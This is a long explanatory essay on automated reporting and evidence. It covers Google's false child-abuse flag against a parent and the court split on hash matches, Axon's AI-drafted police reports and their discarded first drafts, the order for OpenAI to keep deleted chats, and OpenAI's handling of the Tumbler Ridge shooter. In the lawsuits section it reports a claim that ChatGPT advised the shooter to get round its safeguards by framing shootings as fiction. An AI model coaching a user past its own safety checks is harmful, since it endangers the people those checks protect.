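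### A photo taken for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco took photos of his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, who diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them as possible abuse. Two days after he took them, Google shut his account, and he lost his email, stored photos and phone number. Google also reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Kashmir Hill told the story in The New York Times in August 2022, calling him only Mark.

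San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the contents of the account, and their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator replied that he could do nothing and that Mark would have to talk to the company. Mark appealed to Google using the police report, and Google rejected the appeal. It later told him that it would permanently delete the account, and by then the police had the only other copy, on a thumb drive.

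Google said in its defense that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and that a search of the account had turned up an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video was probably an ordinary family moment. By Hill's account, a person at Google would have checked the photos after the software flagged them, so human review did not prevent the mistake. The reviewer did not have the messages to the doctor's office.

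The police cleared Mark of a crime, but that did not oblige Google to take him back as a customer, and it did not undo the report. According to Hill, NCMEC's tally of more than 4,260 potential new child victims for 2021 included Mark's son.

### Why it matters whether anyone looked

A human reviewer may miss a mistake, but whether one looked at the file can determine what police may do next without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but under the *private search doctrine*, police may repeat a private party's search without one if they go no further. If a courier company opens a damaged parcel and finds white powder, an agent may look at the powder too. Courts disagree about whether a computer's hash match counts as opening the file.

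In *Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software found a match for one of an email's four attachments. NCMEC then opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government for this purpose and held that its search went beyond AOL's, because the email and the other three attachments might have contained anything. The court did not decide whether NCMEC could have opened the matched attachment alone.

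In *Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google had matched to previously identified abuse images but that nobody there had viewed. The court reasoned that Google knew only that the images matched, while the officer learned what they showed by opening them.

In *Maher*, the Second Circuit agreed. Google had answered "No" on NCMEC's form when asked whether it had viewed the "entire contents" of the file. The court held that a reviewer's earlier look at a matching picture from someone else's file could not remove Maher's own right to privacy. It compared the hash to a label on a box of film, reasoning that police who have read the label still need a warrant to watch the film.

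The Eleventh Circuit rejected that comparison in July 2026. It reasoned that a hash is calculated from the whole file, so an exact match means a reviewer has already seen the same picture and police will learn nothing important by opening it. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree, while the Fourth has sided with the Second and Ninth.

For exact matches, the Eleventh Circuit seems to have the better technical argument. But it also had more evidence, since Google's report in that case included a code for the type of abuse and witnesses gave uncontradicted testimony that hashes are reliable. In *Maher* the government apparently offered no evidence on the reliability of Google's system, which Google itself described as able to flag "very similar" images as well as identical ones. Some of the disagreement between the courts may come from how much information accompanied the match, though the Second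 Circuit's point about whose file the reviewer saw would still apply if the report had been more informative.

Loose matches are harder to defend as private searches. The D.C. Circuit declined to accept one and knew of no court that had. Wisconsin's Supreme Court may have come close to doing so in January 2026. It let police open a Snapchat video that NCMEC had matched only to "visually similar files", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant petitioned the US Supreme Court in April, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

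Judge Randolph, concurring in the D.C. case, thought the court did not need to decide this question. He reasoned that Google's customers cannot expect privacy for CSAM because Google tells them that it may look for such files and will report them. The Second Circuit had already answered a similar argument from the government by pointing out that Google said in its terms that it might review content, but added "please don't assume that we do."

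### What an empty field costs

The convictions in *Maher* and *Johnson* both stood, largely because the officers had reasonably believed they needed no warrant. An officer in New York would now have trouble relying on that belief. Where courts require a warrant, getting one can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the details an application needs, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*. If a report leaves blank whether anyone viewed the file, an officer should treat the blank as a "No".

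Sullivan's case shows how awkward this can be. He had drafted an application to search the man's whole account when a prosecutor, unsure of the law, told him to get a warrant for the reported videos first. The magistrate judge found good grounds for the warrant but refused to sign it because he thought Sullivan didn't need it. More than five years later, the appeals court still would not say whether the judge had been right.

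A Google employee could have spared Sullivan this by watching a few of the videos and noting that on the form. But companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025. Viewing each for one minute would take about 500 people a year of full-time work and expose them to extremely disturbing material. It would make more sense for companies to have people view the files police are most likely to need, and to say clearly which ones they viewed.

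Other fields on the report form matter just as much. More than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offense had happened, so it could not refer them to a particular police force. Since October 2023, the form has also let companies mark images and videos as AI-made. From 2023 to 2025 they marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. If nobody marks an AI-made image, investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist.

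### Complaints from 2024 to 2026

Many of these complaints are old. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, examined the system for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at NCMEC and the platforms. According to Newser's *Child Sex Abuse Tip Line May Soon Be Flooded by AI*, almost half of the previous year's reports were usable. The rest mostly lacked information or concerned images that people had already reported repeatedly. The researchers thought better labeling by platforms would be a fairly easy improvement.

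NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, which usually include user details, the imagery and a possible location. (Referrals and the less useful "informational" reports add up to more than the total, so NCMEC must have counted some reports twice.) A referral only means that NCMEC thought the report contained enough information, so the figure may overstate the apparent improvement since 2023. Where police gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they found over 80% unusable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). That share is high, even though dissatisfied officers may be more likely to send feedback.

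Officers from the task forces made similar complaints in February 2026, when they testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. They said the company's automated tools were sending them thousands of "junk" tips, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026). Some tips described nothing criminal. Others pointed to a possible crime, but the pictures or messages that would prove it were missing or blacked out, according to Briefly's *Meta's AI sending junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*.

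They were testifying in a case against the company, but NCMEC independently told the Senate committee about quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports and about false positives from a tool meant to detect users who may be lying about their age. Meta (2026) replied that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description and pointed to its long record of investing in child safety.

The largest batch of false reports came from Amazon, which scanned public web data for known CSAM before training its AI models on it. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible instances. Amazon (2026) told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that its staff later reviewed them and confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250. The scan used hash matching, which is supposed to be nearly infallible, but according to NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material*, Amazon had set it to report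 too much rather than miss anything.

Even the correct reports were useless to police at first, because they did not include the source of the pictures. Amazon had told NCMEC in 2024 that this would happen, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But in 2026 Amazon supplied web addresses for the confirmed material "where available", so it could probably have given NCMEC some of them earlier.

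The reports also distorted public statistics. NCMEC counted them as related to generative AI, and many readers took the resulting surge to mean that people were using AI to make far more abuse images. Amazon then explained that none of its reports concerned AI-made images, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The post described all the reports as known CSAM, but only 4,376 turned out to be, and Amazon has retracted the rest. NCMEC has cut the 2025 figure on its web page about generative AI from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000", but its annual report still says 1.5 million.

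### What the law rewards

Amazon's retraction came after the Senate had started asking questions, and the law gives companies little reason to be careful before that point. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report CSAM can be fined, and the REPORT Act of 2024 raised the maximum for the largest platforms to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones. The act also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, though it is harder to say when an AI company should report a user's chats. Another provision protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make, unless they acted with malice or recklessly, so a company risks very little by sending a bad report.

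Some of the officers in New Mexico suspected that platforms were flagging too much to avoid penalties. That may be partly true, but the fines apply only to deliberate failures, so a company that reviewed a doubtful picture and honestly judged it lawful would face little risk. Reviewing the picture costs money, though, while sending it to NCMEC is almost free. The wider reporting duty must also account for some of the increase, as reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%.

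Fining companies for false reports would be risky, because scanning is voluntary and they could stop, which would harm children. In 2025 NCMEC marked over 53,000 reports for urgent police attention, some of them because a child was in immediate danger. Reaching a child in time matters much more than a few wasted hours for a detective. Reports also help to get pictures taken down, which matters to victims for years. Images of one child have appeared in more than 1.4 million submissions over two decades.

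Urgent reports made up only about one in 400 of the total, and NCMEC staff find some of them by reading chats and looking at files. Large numbers of useless reports could therefore delay an urgent one. Better reports would help children as well as people like Mark, and some improvements would take little effort, such as stating whether a person viewed the file or whether the match was exact.

The REPORT Act fixed one retention problem by requiring platforms to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days. In *Maher*, Google made its report on 28 January 2020, NCMEC forwarded it on 16 March, and the investigator swore her affidavit for a warrant to search the email accounts on 21 July, 175 days after the report. The file was still in the account, but unless police had asked for more time, the old rule would have let Google delete its copy in April. The year is a minimum, and the Act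 does not require anyone to delete a report after police have cleared the person accused in it.

In August 2026 NCMEC wrote to Senator Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had significantly improved their reports. This account comes from the senator's own office, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), but NCMEC had been scathing about the same companies in March. Amazon now has people check what it finds on the public web before reporting it. X.AI has resent its earlier reports with fuller details of users and their locations, and Grindr has begun to do the same. Most of these changes give police more to act on. Companies can also retract reports, as Amazon did with a million of its own, but the law doesn't require them to, even when police have found that no crime occurred.

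## Police reports drafted by AI and the missing first draft

An officer who receives a report from Google may not know whether a person has looked at the file. Similarly, a language model may have written some of the sentences in a police report, and the lawyers who read it cannot tell which. The best-documented AI tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest producer of police body cameras.

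A police report is often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that these reports influence decisions about probable cause, detention before trial and plea bargains. The people who make those decisions have always been able to treat the report as one officer's account.

### From the body camera to the courtroom

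Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process.

1. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, where software transcribes it. The officer can ask for a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer chooses the recording and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether police made an arrest. The officer can also type or dictate further details for the model to work into the text.
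3. The model writes a narrative of up to about 800 words. It uses the transcript and not the video, so it has no information about anything that nobody mentioned aloud. It leaves some bracketed blanks for the officer to fill.
4. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement. The default wording says that the officer has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches their recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

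The report then goes to a supervisor for approval, and from there to prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. Insurers and misconduct investigators may use it too.

Axon offers departments several optional checks. Draft One can insert absurd errors, such as a spy network of trained squirrels, and withhold the text until the officer removes them, but an officer can spot these errors while skimming. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though moving words around counts as changing them. Officers who paste the text into another records system can copy up to half of it, in small pieces, before they have to sign. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents involving an arrest, but a department can remove that restriction.

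### One disputed sentence

Suppose a signed report contains the sentence "The subject made a threatening gesture," a phrase EFF uses as an example of something either the officer or the model might have added. Suppose also that the man says he was pointing at his front door, and that the camera was facing the wrong way.

If the department has not kept the first draft, its log shows that the officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the software wrote. In court, the officer can say that he saw the gesture, or that the software must have added it and he missed it, and nobody can check either answer. A court order can't recover the draft, because a court can only preserve records that still exist, such as a company's chat logs.

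If the department has kept the draft, the lawyers can compare it with the signed report.

| What the first draft contains | What probably happened | What a lawyer can ask the officer |
|---|---|---|
| No gesture | The officer added the sentence | What did you see? |
| "He raised his hand" | The officer made a neutral description into an accusation | Why did you change it? |
| The disputed sentence | The model wrote it and the officer left it in | Do you remember a gesture, or did you miss this? |

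This stops an officer from blaming the software for his own words and protects one who made an honest mistake, but it doesn't prove whether the man threatened anyone.

The last row has a weakness, because the officer might have typed "threatening gesture" into the box for further details, in which case the model only repeated the officer's words. Axon does not store what officers type or dictate in that box, and its log shows only that they added something. To establish who introduced the phrase, a department would have to keep those entries as well as the draft.

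### Why Axon did not keep drafts

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals and marketing. At the time, Axon saved neither the first draft nor the edited versions, so the draft was lost once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window.

An Axon product manager had told police at a recorded discussion, "We don't store the original draft and that's by design." He said Axon did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors, and that departments would not have to worry about extra copies. A colleague compared the draft to the versions an officer discards while using a word processor, which nobody expects a department to keep.

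The worry about extra copies is reasonable, since a draft can name victims and witnesses. But the department already keeps the final report and usually the recording, so keeping the draft under the same restrictions adds fairly little risk. The word processor comparison is weaker, because an officer writes every sentence of a typed draft, while a sentence in a Draft One report may come from the officer or the AI, and the discarded draft is the best evidence of which one wrote it.

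EFF also found that some departments could not say which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for those words. Axon itself was tracking the use of Draft One and exported the data for one Colorado department that asked. This complaint is now partly out of date, because Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report covering all of a department's officers.

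Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025), written shortly before EFF published, describes a program in which software compared drafts with submitted reports to learn what officers changed. Axon would remove personal information and could keep summaries of the edits for seven years. Departments could withdraw from the program. The program is a sensible way to improve a product, but it let Axon study officers' corrections while a police chief who wanted to do the same had no draft to examine.

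### King County's refusal

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided in September 2024 not to accept any narrative written with AI. GeekWire obtained the memo in which Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor, explained the decision to local police chiefs.

Clark objected to public chatbots such as ChatGPT because police may not put confidential case information into them. Draft One met the confidentiality rules, but he thought officers would approve drafts with small errors. In one otherwise excellent report, the software had mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. Officers sign these reports under penalty of perjury. Clark warned that an officer who repeats such a mistake in court and blames the software will have no draft to support his claim.

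An officer with a false report on file might have to explain it each time he testifies in later cases. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that damages a police witness's credibility. The memo is persuasive partly because it comes from prosecutors, who depend on police reports and did not want to discredit the officers who write them.

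Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the transcript, that the company had tuned the model to minimise speculation, and that officers remain responsible for their reports. Its statement did not address the missing draft.

A ban also depends on officers admitting that they used AI. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint that a Seattle sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly to help write internal reports. He acknowledged using AI but denied entering sensitive information. His department had warned officers about unsecured tools but had no AI policy.

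### California's SB 524 and Utah's SB 180

California instead allowed AI-drafted reports if departments kept the first draft. SB 524 became law in October 2025 and required departments to adopt a policy by 1 January 2026, according to LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*.

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires a report to name each AI program used and to state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct. The department must keep the model's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. The vendor may not sell or share the department's data, and may use it only for the department's purposes or to comply with a court order. But the vendor may access the data to fix faults, reduce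 bias, improve accuracy or refine the system, which probably lets it analyze officers' edits.

The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This addresses much of Axon's concern about disclosure, because a defence lawyer cannot treat the model's mistake as something the officer once said. SB 524 does not itself give the defence a right to see the draft, but a lawyer who reads the notice on the report will know that a draft should exist and can request it.

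An earlier version of California's SB 524 would have required police departments to keep every draft. Under the final law, if a supervisor asks for a change after the officer's first edit, comparing the two surviving versions, the AI's first draft and the final report, will not show when the wording changed. The law defines AI to include systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot. It sets no specific penalty for violations.

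Utah's SB 180 requires less. According to EFF's review of 2025, a report written with AI must carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that it is accurate. In the case of the threatening gesture, a Utah court would learn that AI had helped write the report but not whether it had written that sentence.

When SB 524 passed, departments could not have used Draft One lawfully without a change to the product. Axon then announced an option, for release in December 2025, to save the original draft. It is off by default, so each California department has to turn it on. A second setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recording it was based on. A department that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using that setting, and Axon warns such departments in its guide not to enable it.

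Departments can therefore comply, but outsiders have few ways to find out which ones do. KQED reported in 2024 that police in East Palo Alto, Campbell, San Mateo, Bishop and Fresno were using or testing Draft One. There seems to be no public count of how many departments now save their drafts. According to EFF, California exempts police reports from public records requests, which makes independent checks difficult.

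At the start of 2026, San Diego police prohibited AI-written reports. McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that on 31 July the department asked companies for information about tools that could help write them, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. The police chief, Scott Wahl, thinks AI could speed up report writing. Aarons (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training* that the officers' union would rather the city paid for more staff first.

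### Does it save time?

In Axon's publicity for Draft One, an officer at a department testing the tool said it had cut the time spent on reports by 82%. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. They found no significant difference in time between the two groups.

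The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, but a few reports had stayed open for so long that the 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. That result could not rule out a large benefit. With the longest 5% of reports left out, officers without the tool averaged 47 minutes, and officers with it took about three minutes longer, with an interval from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. An 82% saving would have been almost 39 minutes.

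One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers must also enter details of each person they spoke to and each item they collected. The trial took place in 2024 at a single department, with officers new to the tool, and a later version might do better. But EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also gave up Draft One after three months because checking the drafts took up much of the time saved. The ACLU suggests that if some officers still feel that such tools save them time, it may be because correcting a model's draft is more interesting than writing from scratch.

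### Are the reports accurate?

In a 2026 experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones AI had helped to write. According to the ACLU, 20 were Draft One reports. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports lower on accuracy, equivalent to moving a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

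The accuracy result is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.038, the researchers tested several qualities, and they found no difference in overall quality. The ratings also measured how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the video. The detection finding matters more for King County's policy, because prosecutors are unlikely to recognise an AI-written narrative if experienced supervisors cannot.

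Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. Practice might improve their results, but many officers who use these tools may also have had little training.

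### What the officer's signature settles

Axon holds that the officer who signs a report is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. There are good reasons for this rule. The officer was at the scene, had the chance to correct the text and has sworn to it. People often sign statements that lawyers drafted for them, and police filled in templates long before they had language models. The rule also gives the accused a named person to cross-examine. If officers could escape blame by faulting the software, they would have less reason to read the draft carefully.

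The signature settles who must answer for a false report, but it helps much less with finding out how the falsehood got there or preventing the next one. The Carnegie Mellon officers missed a knife even though they were looking for mistakes, and an officer at the end of a shift, reading a fluent account of an event he attended, may do worse.

The signature also depends on the officer's memory, which the draft may already have influenced. An officer who reads that a man made a threatening gesture may come to remember one. The ACLU considers this problem unsolvable even in theory. A department could reduce it by having officers dictate what they remember before they see any AI text. Draft One already has a place for officers to do this, but Axon discards the dictation.

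The officer also cannot explain why the model wrote a particular sentence. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that the algorithms belong to the vendor and are closed to police and everyone else in the criminal justice system. If the model tends to infer a threatening gesture when an officer shouts, each officer who signs such a report will appear to have made an isolated mistake. A department could find the pattern by comparing its saved drafts with the videos, but only Axon could change the model.

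## Chat logs: who must keep them and who must pass them on

Axon discarded its first drafts before any court could ask for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was also deleting records that might have served as evidence, often because users had asked it to. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered it to stop. The next month, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over what she had written about gun violence but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

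### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train language models. They want ChatGPT's output logs because some answers may reproduce those articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws" around the world as reasons for deleting chats.

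By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would save such chats without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore ordered the company on 13 May to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. OpenAI (2025) asked her the next day to reconsider, arguing that the order went against its "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". She declined. At a hearing on 27 May she said that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

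District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Even a few such users can distort the evidence, though the inference may seem unfair to people who delete chats about a divorce or an illness. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 chats reproduce an article, and users delete five of those and 99 of the other 990. Five of the remaining 896 chats reproduce an article, which is 0.56%, compared with the true rate of 1%.

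A much narrower order could have dealt with this problem. If OpenAI had saved a random one in every thousand deleted chats, the publishers could have measured how deleted chats differed from surviving ones, and the other 99.9% would still have been deleted. The actual order covered most ordinary users, free and paying. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which the company stores no log of prompts or answers.

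### One deleted chat, four retention periods

Suppose a woman in London describes her illness to a health app that a small company has built on OpenAI's model, then deletes the chat on 1 June 2025. The terms in the first two rows of the table are invented but typical.

| Source of the duty | How long the chat should last |
|---|---|
| The app company's promise to the woman | It should disappear at once |
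| OpenAI's contract with the app company | Up to 30 days |
| UK privacy law | Generally no longer than necessary, and not after a valid request to erase it |
| Wang's order | Until the court ends the duty |

OpenAI had to obey the court. The app company would then have broken its promise to the woman without having chosen to, and she might not have known that OpenAI had a copy. The conflict with privacy law may have been smaller than OpenAI suggested, because UK law makes an exception for data needed in legal claims. But it is debatable how far that exception covers millions of people with no connection to the case.

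OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It could therefore delete the Londoner's chat after almost four months, but would have had to keep it with no end date if she had written it in Toronto. OpenAI also agreed to continue saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, mostly small news sites, wherever their users were.

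### Who bore the risk

While OpenAI kept the logs, users bore most of the risk. A thief could have stolen chats they believed were gone, and the police could perhaps have obtained them with a warrant. OpenAI had to pay for storage, and the publishers no longer had to worry about losing evidence. The users were not parties to the case. OpenAI argued for their privacy, and may well have been sincere, but it also stood to benefit if the publishers had fewer logs to search.

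In a separate order, Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work instead, but Stein affirmed Wang's order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that chats unrelated to the publishers can still bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. For example, if OpenAI argues that ChatGPT rarely reproduces an article, the publishers need to know how many chats contain no reproduced article.

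Wang thought three safeguards were enough to protect users: removing identifying details, limiting what lawyers may do with the logs through a protective order, and reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million. The last safeguard is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI drew the sample at random from 20 billion logs, any one log had a one in 1,000 chance of being included, but someone with 1,000 logs had about a 63% chance of having at least one included.

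*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls the other two safeguards "nonsense", arguing that people can often be identified from supposedly anonymous data with a little work. This is a serious problem for chat logs because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words. The protective order protects users more than the article suggests, since a lawyer who tried to identify them would risk punishment by the court, but it would not stop someone who stole the logs.

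In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter meant to block the reproduction of books and articles. She had not yet decided whether to penalise the company, according to Bloomberg's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

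OpenAI's software had flagged the school shooting suspect's account the previous June, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed what she had written, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police. The company banned her but did not report her. Its rule was to report users who posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

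After the shooting, OpenAI gave its information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI also found that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

The software correctly flagged the chats and people read them, so this case had neither of the faults that spoiled many reports of child abuse material. But the company did not tell the RCMP until eight people were dead. Nobody can say whether a call in June 2025 would have saved them. The RCMP would have had eight months to act, but might have found nothing that justified an arrest. The ban alone achieved little, because it didn't keep her off ChatGPT or alert anyone outside the company to the danger.

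### What changed afterwards

Ann O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that the company would report the June account if it discovered the account today. She said OpenAI had relaxed its reporting criteria because a person planning violence may never discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot, and that experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

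O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests some of it came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had adopted a rule under which it might have reported Van Rootselaar, but had not gone back to her case. Solomon later said the company would review old flags under the new standard and pass on any that met it. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

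A company can review an old flag properly only if it still has the chats. The New York order was in force in June 2025 and had no exception for Canada, so OpenAI could not have deleted Van Rootselaar's chats that month. Publishers had obtained the order in a copyright case, but it also protected evidence about a mass shooting. This is some reason to keep logs longer, though not to keep everyone's. A company could keep the chats behind a serious flag for a few years and delete the rest on schedule.

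Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. The province wanted a law requiring AI companies to report violent content to police, but the federal government's Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, did not include that requirement. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said a federal minister had told her that guidelines would cover the matter instead, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

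Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require chatbot companies to be open about when they report a crisis, and would create a commission that could inspect and fine them, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. In September, after new reports about what ChatGPT had told the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or something further.

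### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Seven families had already sued OpenAI in federal court in California when 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, announced suits in early September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed the company for walking away from mediation. British Columbia sued in October. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing in part that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

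OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn the police. Psychotherapists may have to give a warning when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, but OpenAI told the court that it has no such duty, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Even if the judge finds that it does, the plaintiffs could have trouble if the June 2025 chats described shootings without identifying a victim. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

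The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. The magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers could help OpenAI, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked, or the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the software had detected many requests that it should refuse. It is unclear how many of the refusals any employee saw.

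OpenAI tried to keep the chats quoted in the case under seal, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose of users' electronic communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons, according to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions of weapons advice and of some references to other people. The parties still had to settle what would happen to the complete logs, and by 8 December no ruling had been reported on whether the suits could go ahead.

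A court could learn from the chats what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, but it would need OpenAI's own record of the debate to learn why staff decided against calling the police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is reportedly seeking both the chats and that record (Lee, 2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*).

### When a company should call the police

People who want more reporting and people who want less do not always say exactly where they would draw the line. The main positions in the Canadian debate are these:

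- OpenAI reports a user when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff review the flagged chats first.
- British Columbia wants a legal duty to report "violent content". Taken literally, this would include a novelist's murder scene, so a workable law would have to be narrower.
- Bill C-34 would leave the decision to call the police with the company. It would, however, require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone.
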